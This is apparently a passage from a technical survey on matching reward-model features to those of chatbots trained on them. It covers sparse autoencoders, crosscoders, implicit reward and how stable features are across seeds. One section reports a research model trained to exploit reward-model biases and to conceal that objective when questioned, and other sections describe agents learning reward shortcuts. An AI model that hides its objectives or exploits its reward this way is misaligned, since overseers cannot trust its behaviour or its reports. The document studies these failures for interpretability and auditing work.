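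Comparing directions also requires the two networks to share coordinates. They probably still do if both come from the same base model and fine-tuning changed it only slightly. If the base models differ, the cosine between two directions doesn't measure whether they represent the same concept. Even for a concept that both networks represent perfectly, the cosine would probably be like that of two random directions, typically about 0.016 in magnitude in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

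### Why an agent can differ from its reward model

Reinforcement learning changes a chatbot through the responses it writes, so a reward model's preference affects training only if some of those responses trigger it. The reward model Skywork-V2-8B favours three spaces between words in answers about politics. If a chatbot wrote that way once in ten million responses and its training sampled one million, the expected number of such responses would be 0.1, and there would be about a 90% chance that the preference never affected training.

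Common traits get far more reinforcement. Suppose that a share p of the chatbot's responses has some trait, that the trait adds e to the score, and that it is unrelated to anything else that affects the score. After a small amount of training, the change in how often the trait appears is roughly proportional to

p(1 − p)e.

A trait that appears in half of all responses and adds 0.1 to the score gives 0.025. A trait that appears in one response out of 10,000 and adds 2 gives 0.0002. The weaker preference therefore changes the chatbot's behaviour about 125 times as much. Ranking a reward model's concepts only by their effect on the score would put these two traits in the wrong order.

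The agent also needs features that a reward model doesn't. A chatbot writing a proof has to track which step comes next, whereas a reward model scores the finished proof and may represent only whether it looks complete. The reward can strengthen the chatbot's step-tracking even if the reward model has no feature for it, so a concept that appears only in the chatbot is not evidence that training went wrong.

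### One dictionary for several models

The simplest way to compare features is to apply a single SAE to the base model, the reward model and the chatbot, so that each feature has the same number in all three. A researcher can then run the same texts through each model and subtract one model's average feature activations from another's. If each model were run on its own outputs instead, a chatbot that writes more lists would seem to have a stronger list feature merely because its input contained more lists.

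Researchers have studied features in reward models and trained agents separately. *SteerRM* (2026) applied public SAEs with 131,072 features per layer, trained on the Llama 3.1 8B base model, to a reward model. It tested at which of two positions in the network the SAE's reconstruction better preserved the reward model's original behaviour. *SAEPO* (2026) gave the same mathematics and code texts to a small Qwen3 model before and after reinforcement learning. Between 94.3% and 97.1% of the 1,000 most frequently active features were still in the top 1,000 after training.

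That overlap suggests that a fixed dictionary could work, but it is a poor measure of how much the model changed, because a feature can stay in the top 1,000 while its strength halves. Between 29 and 57 features did leave the list, and that many could account for an important change in style. A study that uses a dictionary trained only on the base model should also report how much the reconstruction error grows in each fine-tuned model.

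A crosscoder avoids favouring one model, because it learns a single dictionary from several models at once. It reads all the models' activations on the same text and produces one list of feature strengths, but each feature has a separate direction in each model:

h_rm ≈ c_rm + f₁u₁ + f₂u₂ + … + f_M u_M

h_chat ≈ c_chat + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + f_M v_M.

Here uᵢ is feature i's direction in the reward model and vᵢ is its direction in the chatbot. Comparing their lengths shows where the feature belongs:

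share = |uᵢ| / (|uᵢ| + |vᵢ|).

A share near 1 means the feature exists mainly in the reward model, a share near 0 means it exists mainly in the chatbot, and a share near 0.5 means both have it. If the crosscoder reads the last layer, w · uᵢ gives the feature's weight in the score. This would directly link a concept that raises reward to a direction in the chatbot.

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) trained a crosscoder on three versions of a Qwen model: the base model, one fine-tuned on example answers, and one trained with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning produced many features that were highly specific to that version. Reinforcement learning produced far fewer and mostly changed the strength of features that all three versions shared. The study did not include a reward model, but its result is encouraging for adding one, since shared features are the ones that can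 be compared across models.

A feature that a crosscoder finds in only one model needs a further check, because the other model may have a weaker version of it. Many crosscoders are trained with a penalty on the lengths of their directions, which can shrink a weak direction to zero. Fitting an ordinary probe for the same concept in the other model would reveal the weaker version.

When the reward model and the chatbot have different base models, their activations first need to be mapped into a shared space. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) does this for language models and trains one SAE in that space on activations from Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3. The SAE left 13.2% to 14.5% of the variance unexplained in those four models, and 10.6% in OLMo, which was not used to train it.

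The study also reports that the shared SAE keeps 93.8% to 98.8% of the usefulness of an SAE trained on each model separately. These figures may overstate its quality, because the baseline is replacing the activation with zeros, which does great damage. For example, if zeros raise a model's prediction loss by 8, its own SAE by 0.2 and the shared SAE by 0.4, the shared SAE scores (8 − 0.4) / (8 − 0.2), or 97%, although it raises the loss twice as much as the model's own SAE. It is also not yet known whether such a translation works for a reward model, whose last layers no longer serve to predict words.

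### The reward implied by a chatbot's behaviour

A chatbot's probabilities show which way its behaviour has moved, without any dictionary. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the chatbot gives response y to prompt x, and let π_ref(y|x) be the same probability before RLHF. RLHF maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

where β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from earlier behaviour. The exact solution is

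π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) = r(x, y) − β log Z(x).

The left side is the implicit reward. It equals the reward model's score plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Like C(x) in the Bradley-Terry loss, this term cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt.

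For example, let β be 0.1. Training raises the probability of a direct answer from 0.02 to 0.06 and lowers that of a hedged answer from 0.04 to 0.02. Their implicit rewards are

- direct: 0.1 × log(0.06 / 0.02) = 0.110
- hedged: 0.1 × log(0.02 / 0.04) = −0.069.

The chatbot's gap is 0.179. It has absorbed almost all of the preference if the reward model scores the direct answer 0.18 higher, but only about 36% if the reward model's gap is 0.50. For responses of realistic length, the researcher adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each response before subtracting.

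One can test a concept by computing both gaps over the same contrast pairs and comparing their averages. This needs no sampling, so it also works on texts the chatbot would rarely write. But results for those texts are the hardest to interpret, because training changed their probabilities only as a side effect of changing those of other texts.

The equation holds exactly only for a chatbot that has reached the best possible trade-off, and real training runs stop before that point. Some recipes have no penalty, so β is undefined and only the sign and ranking of the gaps are meaningful. The implicit reward also includes the effect of everything else that happened between the two checkpoints.

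Developers train some chatbots with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses preference pairs without a separate reward model. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, describe DPO as combining reward modelling and policy optimisation in one objective. For these chatbots, the implicit reward takes the place of the reward model's score and is the only reward to examine.

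### Learned feedback patterns in small chatbots

*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* studies whether a model's activations reveal what its feedback taught it. It defines a learned feedback pattern as a change in activations that training causes and that improves performance on the training task. In one experiment, the team knew the exact reward because it came from VADER, a list of words that people had rated from −4 (very negative) to +4 (very positive). The reward for a text was the sum of its word ratings divided by five, capped at both ends.

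After training Pythia and GPT-Neo models on this reward, the team trained SAEs on the five MLP layers whose weights had changed most. They then wrote triples such as "That movie was great", "okay" and "awful", and measured how far the SAE outputs for the positive and negative versions were from those for the neutral one. They trained a probe to predict this distance, negated for negative words. If the model had learned the word list, the probe's predictions should rank words in the same order as VADER.

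The probes' predictions hardly correlated with the words' VADER ratings. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.093 for Pythia-160m, 0.042 for Pythia-70m and 0.023 for GPT-Neo-125m. The paper calls the Pythia-160m result strongly significant (p = 0.014), but the correlation is still weak. A tau of 0.093 means that the probe puts a random pair of words in the right order about 55% of the time. For "precious", which has a VADER rating of 2.7, the GPT-Neo probe predicted −0.81.

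The paper suggests that exact word ratings were too fine-grained for the probe, and notes that it got the sign right for 76% to 82% of positive words and 84% to 92% of negative ones. If these figures and the correlations cover the same words, they are hard to reconcile. A probe that gets that many signs right scores most positive words above most negative ones, which should by itself produce a correlation well above 0.1.

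In a second experiment, the team used DPO to make some models more helpful and harmless and others more toxic. In every model, probes distinguished positive from negative examples at least 99.8% of the time. The accuracy was the same whether training had rewarded harmless or toxic text, as one would expect if the probes simply separated the two kinds of text. Any language model can probably make that distinction before DPO, and the team reported accuracies only for models trained with it. The results show that the models represent the distinction, but not that they learned it from the feedback or that they use it.

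Removing features gave more direct evidence that the models use them. GPT-4 picked out features related to the positive-sentiment task, and setting them to zero lowered the average reward from 1.95 to 1.69 in Pythia-160m and from 2.07 to 1.96 in Pythia-70m, but made no difference in GPT-Neo-125m. Removing the same number of random features would show how much of those small drops was specific to sentiment.

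The implicit reward gives a simpler way to test the same question. "Great" has a VADER rating of 3.1, so it adds 0.62 to the reward compared with a neutral word. With the study's penalty of 0.5, ideal training would multiply the model's odds of choosing "great" over that word by e^(0.62/0.5), or about 3.5. Comparing the two models' probabilities would show whether this happened.

### A chatbot trained to exploit reward-model biases

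In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit biases that reward models supposedly have and to conceal this, then had four teams investigate it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues built a public version of this model on Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

In the replication, the team first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 reward-model biases, such as higher scores for film recommendations or for numbers with needless decimal places. They then used DPO to favour responses that exploited all but five of these biases. This also made the model exploit the five held-out biases more often. Finally, they trained the model not to reveal its objective when questioned. It continued to exploit biases after this stage, but confessions under automated questioning fell almost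 to zero.

Because the model's responses no longer revealed what it was doing, the team analyzed its activations with a public SAE trained on the original Llama model. The interpretability audit in the original study had used an SAE trained partly on the synthetic documents. The team ranked features by their total activation on the token that introduces the assistant's reply and examined the top 20. One of them, feature 30277, was active where the model exploited a bias, such as by inserting a country's population or urging the user to vote. It was also active on the synthetic documents that described the biases.

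This evidence does not establish a common mechanism behind the different behaviours, which is how Sheshadri and colleagues interpret it. In the original Llama model, the feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry and machine learning, so population figures and decimal places might activate it without any hidden objective. Running the original model on the same responses would test this. If the feature were equally active there, it would be responding to the text and not to the objective. Removing the feature and counting how often the trained model still exploits biases would test whether the model depends on it. The team says they cannot tell whether the feature would have helped auditors, since they ran no auditing game.

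The feature also has no counterpart in a reward model. In the replication, the rewards came from a classifier that counted how many of the described biases a response exploited, so there were no learned reward features to match. At most, the chatbot learned a concept *about* reward models from documents. A chatbot could learn a real reward model's preferences through trial and error without such a concept.

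### What reinforcement learning changed in one model

Du and colleagues tracked individual features through training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with several reinforcement learning algorithms, mainly GRPO, and saved 13 checkpoints over 600 steps. They trained one SAE on activations from all the checkpoints, so every checkpoint shared the same 12,288 features. They then measured each feature's drift, which is its average activation at the end of training minus its average at the start.

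About ten features accounted for most of the change, which was largest near the output. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the marks that open and close formulas. Those that weakened responded to the objects and units in the problem and to connecting phrases.

This closely matches the reward, which an automatic check gave only if the answer was correct and inside a required wrapper. The team could therefore score the two requirements separately. They then added the directions of the strengthened features to the original model without further training.

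| Model | Correct and wrapped (%) | Correct in any format (%) | Wrapped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| Original plus the strengthened features | 19.2 | 33.3 | 60.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

Reinforcement learning raised the score mainly by teaching the model to wrap its answers, and steering had the same effect. Steering along random directions did not produce the same peak. Steering recovers around 80% of the gain according to the abstract, but more than 100% according to the figures in the table. The confidence intervals are wide enough to be consistent with either estimate.

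Longer training brought some real improvement in mathematics. After another 2,000 steps, accuracy regardless of answer format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. But about 86% of the feature strengthening happened in the first 50 steps, so the formatting came first.

Another experiment shows that an agent's own responses strongly limit what it can learn. Du and colleagues took 29 problems that a related model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and sampled 64 answers to each from the untrained model. The untrained model solved all 29 at least once, so training had increased the likelihood of solutions the model could already write.

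Some features mattered for the task, although training did not simply switch them on. Removing a set of arithmetic features from the trained model lowered its accuracy on school mathematics from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a comparable set of formatting features barely changed it. Yet strengthening the arithmetic features in the untrained model recovered only 6 of the 34 percentage points gained in training. These features stayed active throughout the trained model's answer but faded during the untrained model's. A reward model that reads only the finished answer does not need to keep such features active in this way.

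The drifts partly agreed across training methods. Across four algorithms, the average rank correlation between the features' drifts was 0.42, and every pair of algorithms correlated positively. For the GRPO and REINFORCE algorithms, the overlap (the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either) was 0.61 for the most weakened features and 0.28 for the most strengthened. These runs changed both the algorithm and the random numbers, so they do not show how much the seed alone would matter.

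The main weakness is the SAE, which left 52% to 54% of the variance in the activations unexplained, so the finding that little changed applies to roughly the half it reconstructed. The team also trained the SAE on the last token of each prompt but used it to interpret the tokens of the answers. And since the reward was a fixed rule, the study is better evidence of how an agent responds to a reward than of whether it copies the concepts of a learned reward model.

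### Learned rewards in simple games

Games let researchers check a learned reward against the true one. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained networks to predict the true reward in several games and examined what the networks had learned. In a small grid game, the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square and 0 otherwise. The goal was in one of two corners, and it disappeared from view when the agent stood on it.

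A map of which pixels affected the prediction suggested that the network did not use the image from before the move, although the true reward depends on it. The team guessed that the network had learned a shortcut, which was to output 0 if a goal is visible and 1 if not. They tested this with images that could not occur in the game. The network output a reward of about 1 for doing nothing when the goal was deleted, and about 0 when the board had two goals and the agent was standing on one of them.

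An agent trained on this wrong rule still played well, even in a new version of the game with two goals. The learned reward there was about 0 on a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, so reaching a goal was still the best option. The rule would fail badly in other settings, such as a game with an object that destroyed every goal, because the network would reward the agent for going to that object.

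In the Atari game Seaquest, the network's prediction depended mainly on the score shown on the screen. Hiding the score made its output much noisier, but an agent trained on that reward still earned 540 points, compared with 712 when the score was visible. The points earned by an agent trained on the true reward fell further, from 1,746 to 934, although hiding the display does not change the true reward. Some of the drop therefore came from the agents or from chance, which comparing only the learned rewards would not have shown.

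Michaud and colleagues conclude that existing tools treat every change in the reward as equally important, although only some changes affect an agent's behaviour. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant leaves the best behaviour unchanged, but swapping the rewards of the two best outcomes can change it completely. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) therefore convert a learned reward into a simpler, equivalent one before displaying it. For a chatbot that receives one score per response, the corresponding step is to remove C(x), the part of the score that depends only on the prompt.

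Michaud and colleagues also argue that a reward should be easier to understand than the agent it trains, since "get to the airport" is simpler than a list of every turn on the way. The argument is weaker for chatbots because their reward models are usually language models with billions of parameters, and judging whether a proof is right can take much the same knowledge as writing it.

### Agents in CoinRun and chess

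In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an agent trained on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player dodges hazards to reach a coin. They edited the network according to what they thought its features did, then checked which hazards made the edited agent fail. This is a demanding test because a wrong interpretation would lead to wrong predictions about the failures. They also proposed that agents trained in more varied environments are easier to interpret. CoinRun generates new levels automatically, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising them.

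CoinRun also shows how an agent can earn a reward without learning the concept behind it. When the coin is always at the right end of the level, moving right and getting the coin earn the same reward. Agents trained this way have learned to move right, and kept doing so after researchers moved the coin. Comparing the agent's behavior with the reward on ordinary levels would show no mismatch.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human concepts in AlphaZero's network, which learned chess by playing against itself (*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2021). The network has two outputs, a prediction of who will win and a probability for each move. These loosely resemble the outputs of a reward model and a chatbot, except that they share all but their last few layers.

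The team probed for about 200 concepts, from simple ones such as having both bishops to overall evaluations by the chess program Stockfish. For comparison, they also trained probes on the board position alone and probes to predict random numbers. Many concepts became easier to decode from the network during training, often starting at about 32,000 steps. A linear probe after the tenth of the network's 20 blocks explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's total score.

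Some concepts, including threats to pieces, were clearest in early blocks and faded in later ones. The network may have used them in intermediate steps and then discarded them. Many probes of reward models read only the last layer, so they would miss such concepts.

McGrath and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from concept values. Material (the value of the pieces on the board) gained weight first, followed by king safety and mobility. These weights measure association, and McGrath and colleagues say their probes can't show causation. Testing causation by intervening is difficult in chess because changing one concept on the board usually changes others.

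The team then repeated the probing on a second training run with a different seed and found very consistent results. They show this with matching sets of plots but do not quantify the agreement. Behaviour was less consistent. They gave four trained networks the position after the first moves of the Ruy Lopez, a standard chess opening, and recorded the probability of each reply.

| Black's reply | Run A (%) | Run B (%) | Run C (%) | Run D (%) |
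|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 | 5.5 | 92.8 | 88.9 | 7.7 |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 85.8 |
| Bishop to c5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Two runs settled on one reply and two on the other. The two moves are about equally good according to chess theory, so chance could decide between them. Self-play may then have magnified a small early lead, because a network that plays one move more often trains more on the positions that follow it. All four runs rejected the bishop move, which was clearly worse, so the seed affected only the choice between the two similarly good moves.

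*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a later study of AlphaZero, searched for concepts without human labels. The team kept only concepts they could teach to another AI agent, then asked four leading grandmasters to learn from examples of them. Teaching is a useful check because a concept that only reflects a quirk of one network should not help another.

### From games to chatbots

AlphaZero's concepts were stable across training runs while its choices varied, and the same seems likely to hold for chatbots. If a reward model scores two ways of opening an answer almost equally, separate training runs could produce chatbots that use different openings, even though every chatbot represents both. We should then expect strong preferences to reappear in retrained chatbots more reliably than weak ones.

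The AlphaZero figures do not carry over to chatbots. AlphaZero starts from random weights, so the seed affects everything it learns. Retraining a chatbot usually starts from the same base model, so its internal concepts should agree more closely across runs than AlphaZero's did. But the rules of chess define the same reward in every run, whereas a reward model may change when it is retrained. Chess concepts also have exact definitions, so a program can compute them for any position, but two probes for "helpfulness" may disagree because people disagree about what is helpful.

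The game studies are more useful for their methods. Counterfactual inputs like those in the grid game are easy to write for a reward model. Researchers can also, in principle, edit a feature in any agent and predict the resulting failure.

### Matching a reward model with its own chatbot

None of these studies matches the features of a learned reward model one by one with those of the chatbot trained on it. No such study seems to have appeared by October 2026, although the field is moving fast enough that one could exist without being widely known. A small team could do this work using public SAEs for common base models.

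A comparison could start with a reward model and a chatbot built on the same base model, plus the chatbot's checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning. For each concept that rewriting had shown to affect the score, researchers would measure how often the earlier checkpoint's responses contained it and use p(1 − p)e to predict how far behaviour should shift. They would then use the implicit reward on contrast pairs to check that prediction. They would need a shared SAE or crosscoder only after that, to test whether the features that carry the concept in the reward model are also the ones that strengthened or weakened in the chatbot.

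The study would also need a second chatbot, trained in the same way but with the scores shuffled among the responses to each prompt. Du and colleagues cite work in which even spurious rewards improved a model's accuracy, so reinforcement learning may cause some changes whatever the reward favours. If a feature shifts equally in both chatbots, the reward model's preferences cannot have caused the shift. The team would also have to repeat the comparison with several seeds before attributing a match to the preference data, because chatbots can diverge when only the reward model's seed changes.

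## Measuring whether a concept survives retraining

Suppose a researcher retrains a reward model with a new seed, trains a new SAE on it, and cannot find the hedging feature that the old model had. The new reward model may not represent hedging, or the new SAE may have divided similar activations into different features. To decide between these explanations, the researcher needs to know how much SAEs trained on the same model differ.

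Several teams have measured how unstable SAEs are by training them with different seeds on one fixed network. They used language, text-embedding and image models, but apparently never a reward model. Their figures give a rough idea of the instability, which could be different for reward models.

### When two features count as a match

An SAE numbers its features in an arbitrary order, so feature 500 in one SAE has no connection with feature 500 in another. Researchers pair features by direction instead. Let d be the direction of a feature in one SAE and e the direction of a feature in the other, both with length 1. The usual rule counts them as a match if

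d · e ≥ 0.7.

The product d · e is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, and a cosine of 0.7 means an angle of about 46 degrees. This is a loose standard, because only 49% of d's squared length lies along e. Still, random directions are very unlikely to meet it. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the nearest to d of 131,072 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.07.

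Some studies let several features share the same nearest partner, while others require one-to-one pairs and use the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. The two methods usually give almost the same results. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, also compare features by their encoder rows, the weights that determine when each feature is active. They count a feature as shared only if pairing by encoder rows and pairing by decoder directions give it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

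*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses the absolute value of the cosine, so exactly opposite directions count as identical. A study of reward models should keep the sign, because adding a direction and adding its opposite move the score in opposite ways.

With more than two SAEs, a researcher can estimate how often a feature returns. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, call this the reappearance probability:

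p = retrainings that contain a match / all retrainings.

A feature that has a match in 19 of 20 retrainings has an estimated probability p of 0.95 of having a match in another. Researchers can estimate p the same way for a named concept in retrained reward models if they decide beforehand what counts as finding it again. For hedging, the criterion could be that the score drops by at least a chosen amount.

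The estimate is rough with few retrainings. If a feature matches in 19 of 20 retrainings, the 95% confidence interval for its true match probability is 0.75 to 0.999. With five retrainings, a feature whose true match probability is 0.75 will match every time in about 24% of studies (0.75⁵) and so appear perfectly stable.

### How much SAEs differ on one model

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) found that SAEs trained on the language model GPT-2 small with different seeds learned similar features, as long as they had to reconstruct the model's activations. When the SAEs were trained only to preserve the model's output probabilities, their features changed a good deal with the seed. An SAE trained only to preserve a reward model's score would probably be even less stable, because one number constrains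 it less than a probability for every word in the vocabulary.

Paulo and Belrose found much less agreement between larger SAEs that used the TopK rule. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on part of Llama 3 8B from different seeds, shared only 30% of their features. Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42%, even though both were trained on the same text in the same order. Comparing more seeds increased the share of features with a match only slowly. When the team compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in each still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

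Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. The average reappearance probability was about 0.75, but about 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) compared SAEs of three sizes on Google's Gemini embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers. The share of features with a match in an SAE trained with a second seed fell as the SAEs grew. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller SAE, with 15 features, on the reasoning model ORZ-7B using five seeds. On average, 14 of the 15 features matched across seeds.

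| Study | Model under study | Features per SAE | Basis for a match | Features matched (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | Encoder and decoder | 30 |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder | 42 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Nearest decoder direction | about 75 |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embedding model | 32,768 | Decoder, one-to-one | 54.5 |
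| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embedding model | 4,096 | Decoder, one-to-one | 87.0 |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embedding model | 512 | Decoder, one-to-one | 91.8 |
| Venhoff and colleagues | ORZ-7B | 15 | One-to-one | 93.3 |

Smaller SAEs appear more stable in the table, but the rows also differ in model, layer and matching rule. Comparisons within a study are safer, and Paulo and Belrose found less overlap when they increased only the number of features. In the Gemini comparison, the largest SAE could also have twice as many features active at once as the smaller two. This may explain part of the drop, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that raising the number of active features from 32 to 80 increased the share of unstable features from 5.3% to 11.8%.

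Although the percentage of matched features falls as SAEs grow, the number rises, from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856 in the Gemini model. A larger SAE therefore finds more reproducible features, along with many more that are not reproducible. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs recover the most common features in their training text first and reach rarer ones as they grow. In support of this, about 70% of the features in a 4,096-feature SAE had a match in all five larger SAEs. A researcher who can train SAEs with several seeds may therefore do better to train large ones and keep the features that recur across seeds than to train small ones.

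Changing the type of SAE also reduces instability. In GPT-2, SAEs with an ordinary sparsity penalty had fewer than 1% unstable features, compared with 5% to 12% for TopK SAEs. But they explained less of the variance in the activations (83% to 86%, compared with 86% to 90% for TopK). Longer training reduced the instability of TopK SAEs up to a point, but about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

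### What the unstable features contain

In GPT-2, stable features carried most of the information needed to predict the next word. Gerasimov and colleagues set groups of features to zero and measured how much the model's predictions worsened. Removing unstable features did much less damage than removing stable ones, even when the team removed four times as many to compensate for their activating less often. The unstable features also tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation.

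Unstable features may matter more in a reward model than in GPT-2, because a feature that helps little in predicting text can still have a large effect on the score. Riggs and Brinkmann found that pieces of web addresses and stock phrases changed their reward model's score, and these surface patterns resemble those in GPT-2's unstable features. Researchers could test whether unstable features matter by training several SAEs on one reward model and calculating how much of the score gap between responses the stable and unstable features each explain.

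A clear label does not show that a feature will reappear when training is repeated with a different seed. Paulo and Belrose found some features with only one of two seeds. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description accurately predicted when the feature was active. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights and got good description scores, although the features were mostly unstable.

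The information in an unstable feature may return even if the feature doesn't. Suppose that part of a model's activations varies in three dimensions, and that one SAE describes it with the directions

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1),

while another SAE uses

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3).

Every cosine between the two sets is either 0.67 or −0.33, so no feature in one set has a match in the other. But both sets span the same three-dimensional space, so projecting that space out of the activations changes the score by the same amount whichever set defines it.

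In GPT-2, the unstable features of different SAEs seem to lie in a similar subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions extracted from one SAE's unstable features also described the unstable features of other SAEs well. They then created artificial data in which 20 of the true features shared only two dimensions. SAEs trained on this data recovered the shared space much better than the individual features, which reappeared only about 25% of the time.

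In GPT-2, however, the shared space of unstable features effectively fills around 60% of the available dimensions. A random subspace of that size would contain about 60% of an arbitrary direction's squared length, so the overlap between seeds is meaningful only as far as it exceeds this baseline.

A sensible precaution for reward models is to group unstable features that respond to similar texts, remove the space they span, and compare the change in score between SAEs. If the changes agree, the SAEs capture the same information but divide it differently among their features.

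### Matching directions can have opposite effects

The rule for matching directions doesn't include the reward direction, so two features can match and still affect the score differently. Take the reward direction w = (0, 1) and the features d = (0.96, 0.28) and e = (0.96, −0.28). Their cosine is 0.96² − 0.28² = 0.84, well above the threshold. But their weights in the score are

- w · d = 0.28
- w · e = −0.28.

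A feature can raise the score while its match in the retrained model lowers it. This can happen when most of the feature's direction is irrelevant to the reward, so that a small change in the rest reverses the sign of the feature's effect.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested matches by their effects, using two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature from the activations at one layer and recorded the change in the model's output, then did the same with its match from another seed's SAE. If a is the change caused by the first removal and b is the change caused by the second, the error is

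error = sum of |b − a|² / sum of |a|²,

where both sums run over the same images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. For example, a match that changes the output in the same direction but by half as much has an error of exactly 0.25 and just passes.

Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the SAE. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches among the features, so pairs must rarely pass by chance.

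Features with similar directions can fail because they are active in different parts of an image, or with different strengths. Li also calculates the error at the layer where the removal takes place:

layer error = 1 + q² − 2qcs.

Here c is the cosine between the two directions, s measures how closely the features' activations agree across the image (1 is perfect agreement), and q is the second feature's overall strength divided by the first's. With equal strengths and perfect agreement, a cosine of 0.7 gives an error of 1 + 1 − 1.4 = 0.6, more than twice the limit. Even with the most favourable value of q, the error is 1 − (cs)², so a pair stays within the limit only if cs is at least 0.87. Since s is at most 1, a cosine of 0.7 is never enough. When Li fitted thresholds to predict which pairs would pass, the threshold for the cosine between decoder directions was 0.96.

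The range from 12% to 70% may not hold for reward models, and Li chose the limit of 0.25 by judgement. But the test would be easier to run on a reward model, because the output is a single number. At the last layer, removing a feature lowers the score by the feature's activation times its weight. A researcher can therefore compare this product for two matched features on the same responses without running the model again.

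### Separating the SAE from the reward model

To distinguish changes in the SAE from changes in the model, a researcher can train several SAEs on each of several retrained models. *PhysSAE* (2026) did this with small networks that learn to solve physics equations, training three networks with different seeds for each equation and three SAEs on each network.

The individual features were very unstable, with an average cosine of about 0.35 between paired features from the same network, but every network had features that tracked physical quantities. For the heat equation, the strongest correlation between any feature and any quantity on the study's list averaged 0.845 over the three networks, with a standard deviation of 0.039. This is encouraging, though the strongest correlation may not have involved the same quantity in each network.

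In a study of reward models, the match rate between SAEs trained on the same model would be a ceiling for the match rate across models. Suppose, hypothetically, that 55% of features match between two SAEs trained on one reward model. If 50% match between SAEs trained on two reward models with different fine-tuning seeds, most of the mismatch comes from the SAEs. If only 20% match, the reward models probably differ.

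Researchers can often avoid the dictionary seed. Reward models with the same base model can often share one SAE, a difference-of-means probe involves no random numbers once the texts are fixed, and a rewriting test uses only the reward models' scores. SAEs are therefore most useful for discovering a concept. Once the concept has a name, probes and rewriting can track it through retraining with less noise.

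### Comparing models with different pretraining seeds

Reward models fine-tuned from the same base model share coordinates, so their concept directions can be compared using cosine similarity. A new pretraining seed changes the initial weights, so the same position in two models' activation vectors need not represent the same thing.

Suppose model A's hidden state has formality as its first coordinate and length as its second, and its reward direction is (1, −0.5). Model B has the coordinates in the opposite order, and its reward direction is (−0.5, 1). Both models score every response as its formality minus half its length. But formality is the direction (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B, so the cosine between the two formality directions is zero. Real networks can differ in more complicated ways than a change of order, and a low cosine between their directions is just as uninformative about whether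 a concept survived retraining.

Comparing activations on the same texts avoids this problem. The researcher runs both models on one set of responses, records each feature's activation on every response, and calculates the correlation. In the example above, the formality features of A and B would correlate perfectly.

Peng and colleagues compared SAE features from Gemini's embedding model and one from Nvidia, using about 89 million texts. Each SAE had 131,072 features, and they found around 11,000 pairs with a correlation of at least 0.7, or 27,000 with a threshold of 0.5. The two models differ in much more than their seeds, so these figures don't measure the effect of a seed. They do show that researchers can find common features in models whose coordinates are unrelated.

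The correlation depends on the choice of texts. If every formal response in the test set is also long, a formality feature in one model will correlate with a length feature in the other. Contrast pairs that differ only in formality would separate the two features.

The simplest way to compare a named concept across reward models is to measure its effect on the score, since all reward models produce a score even when their internal coordinates differ. This measures only whether each model uses the concept, so two models whose scores don't depend on formality will agree even if only one of them represents it.

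### Designing a retraining study

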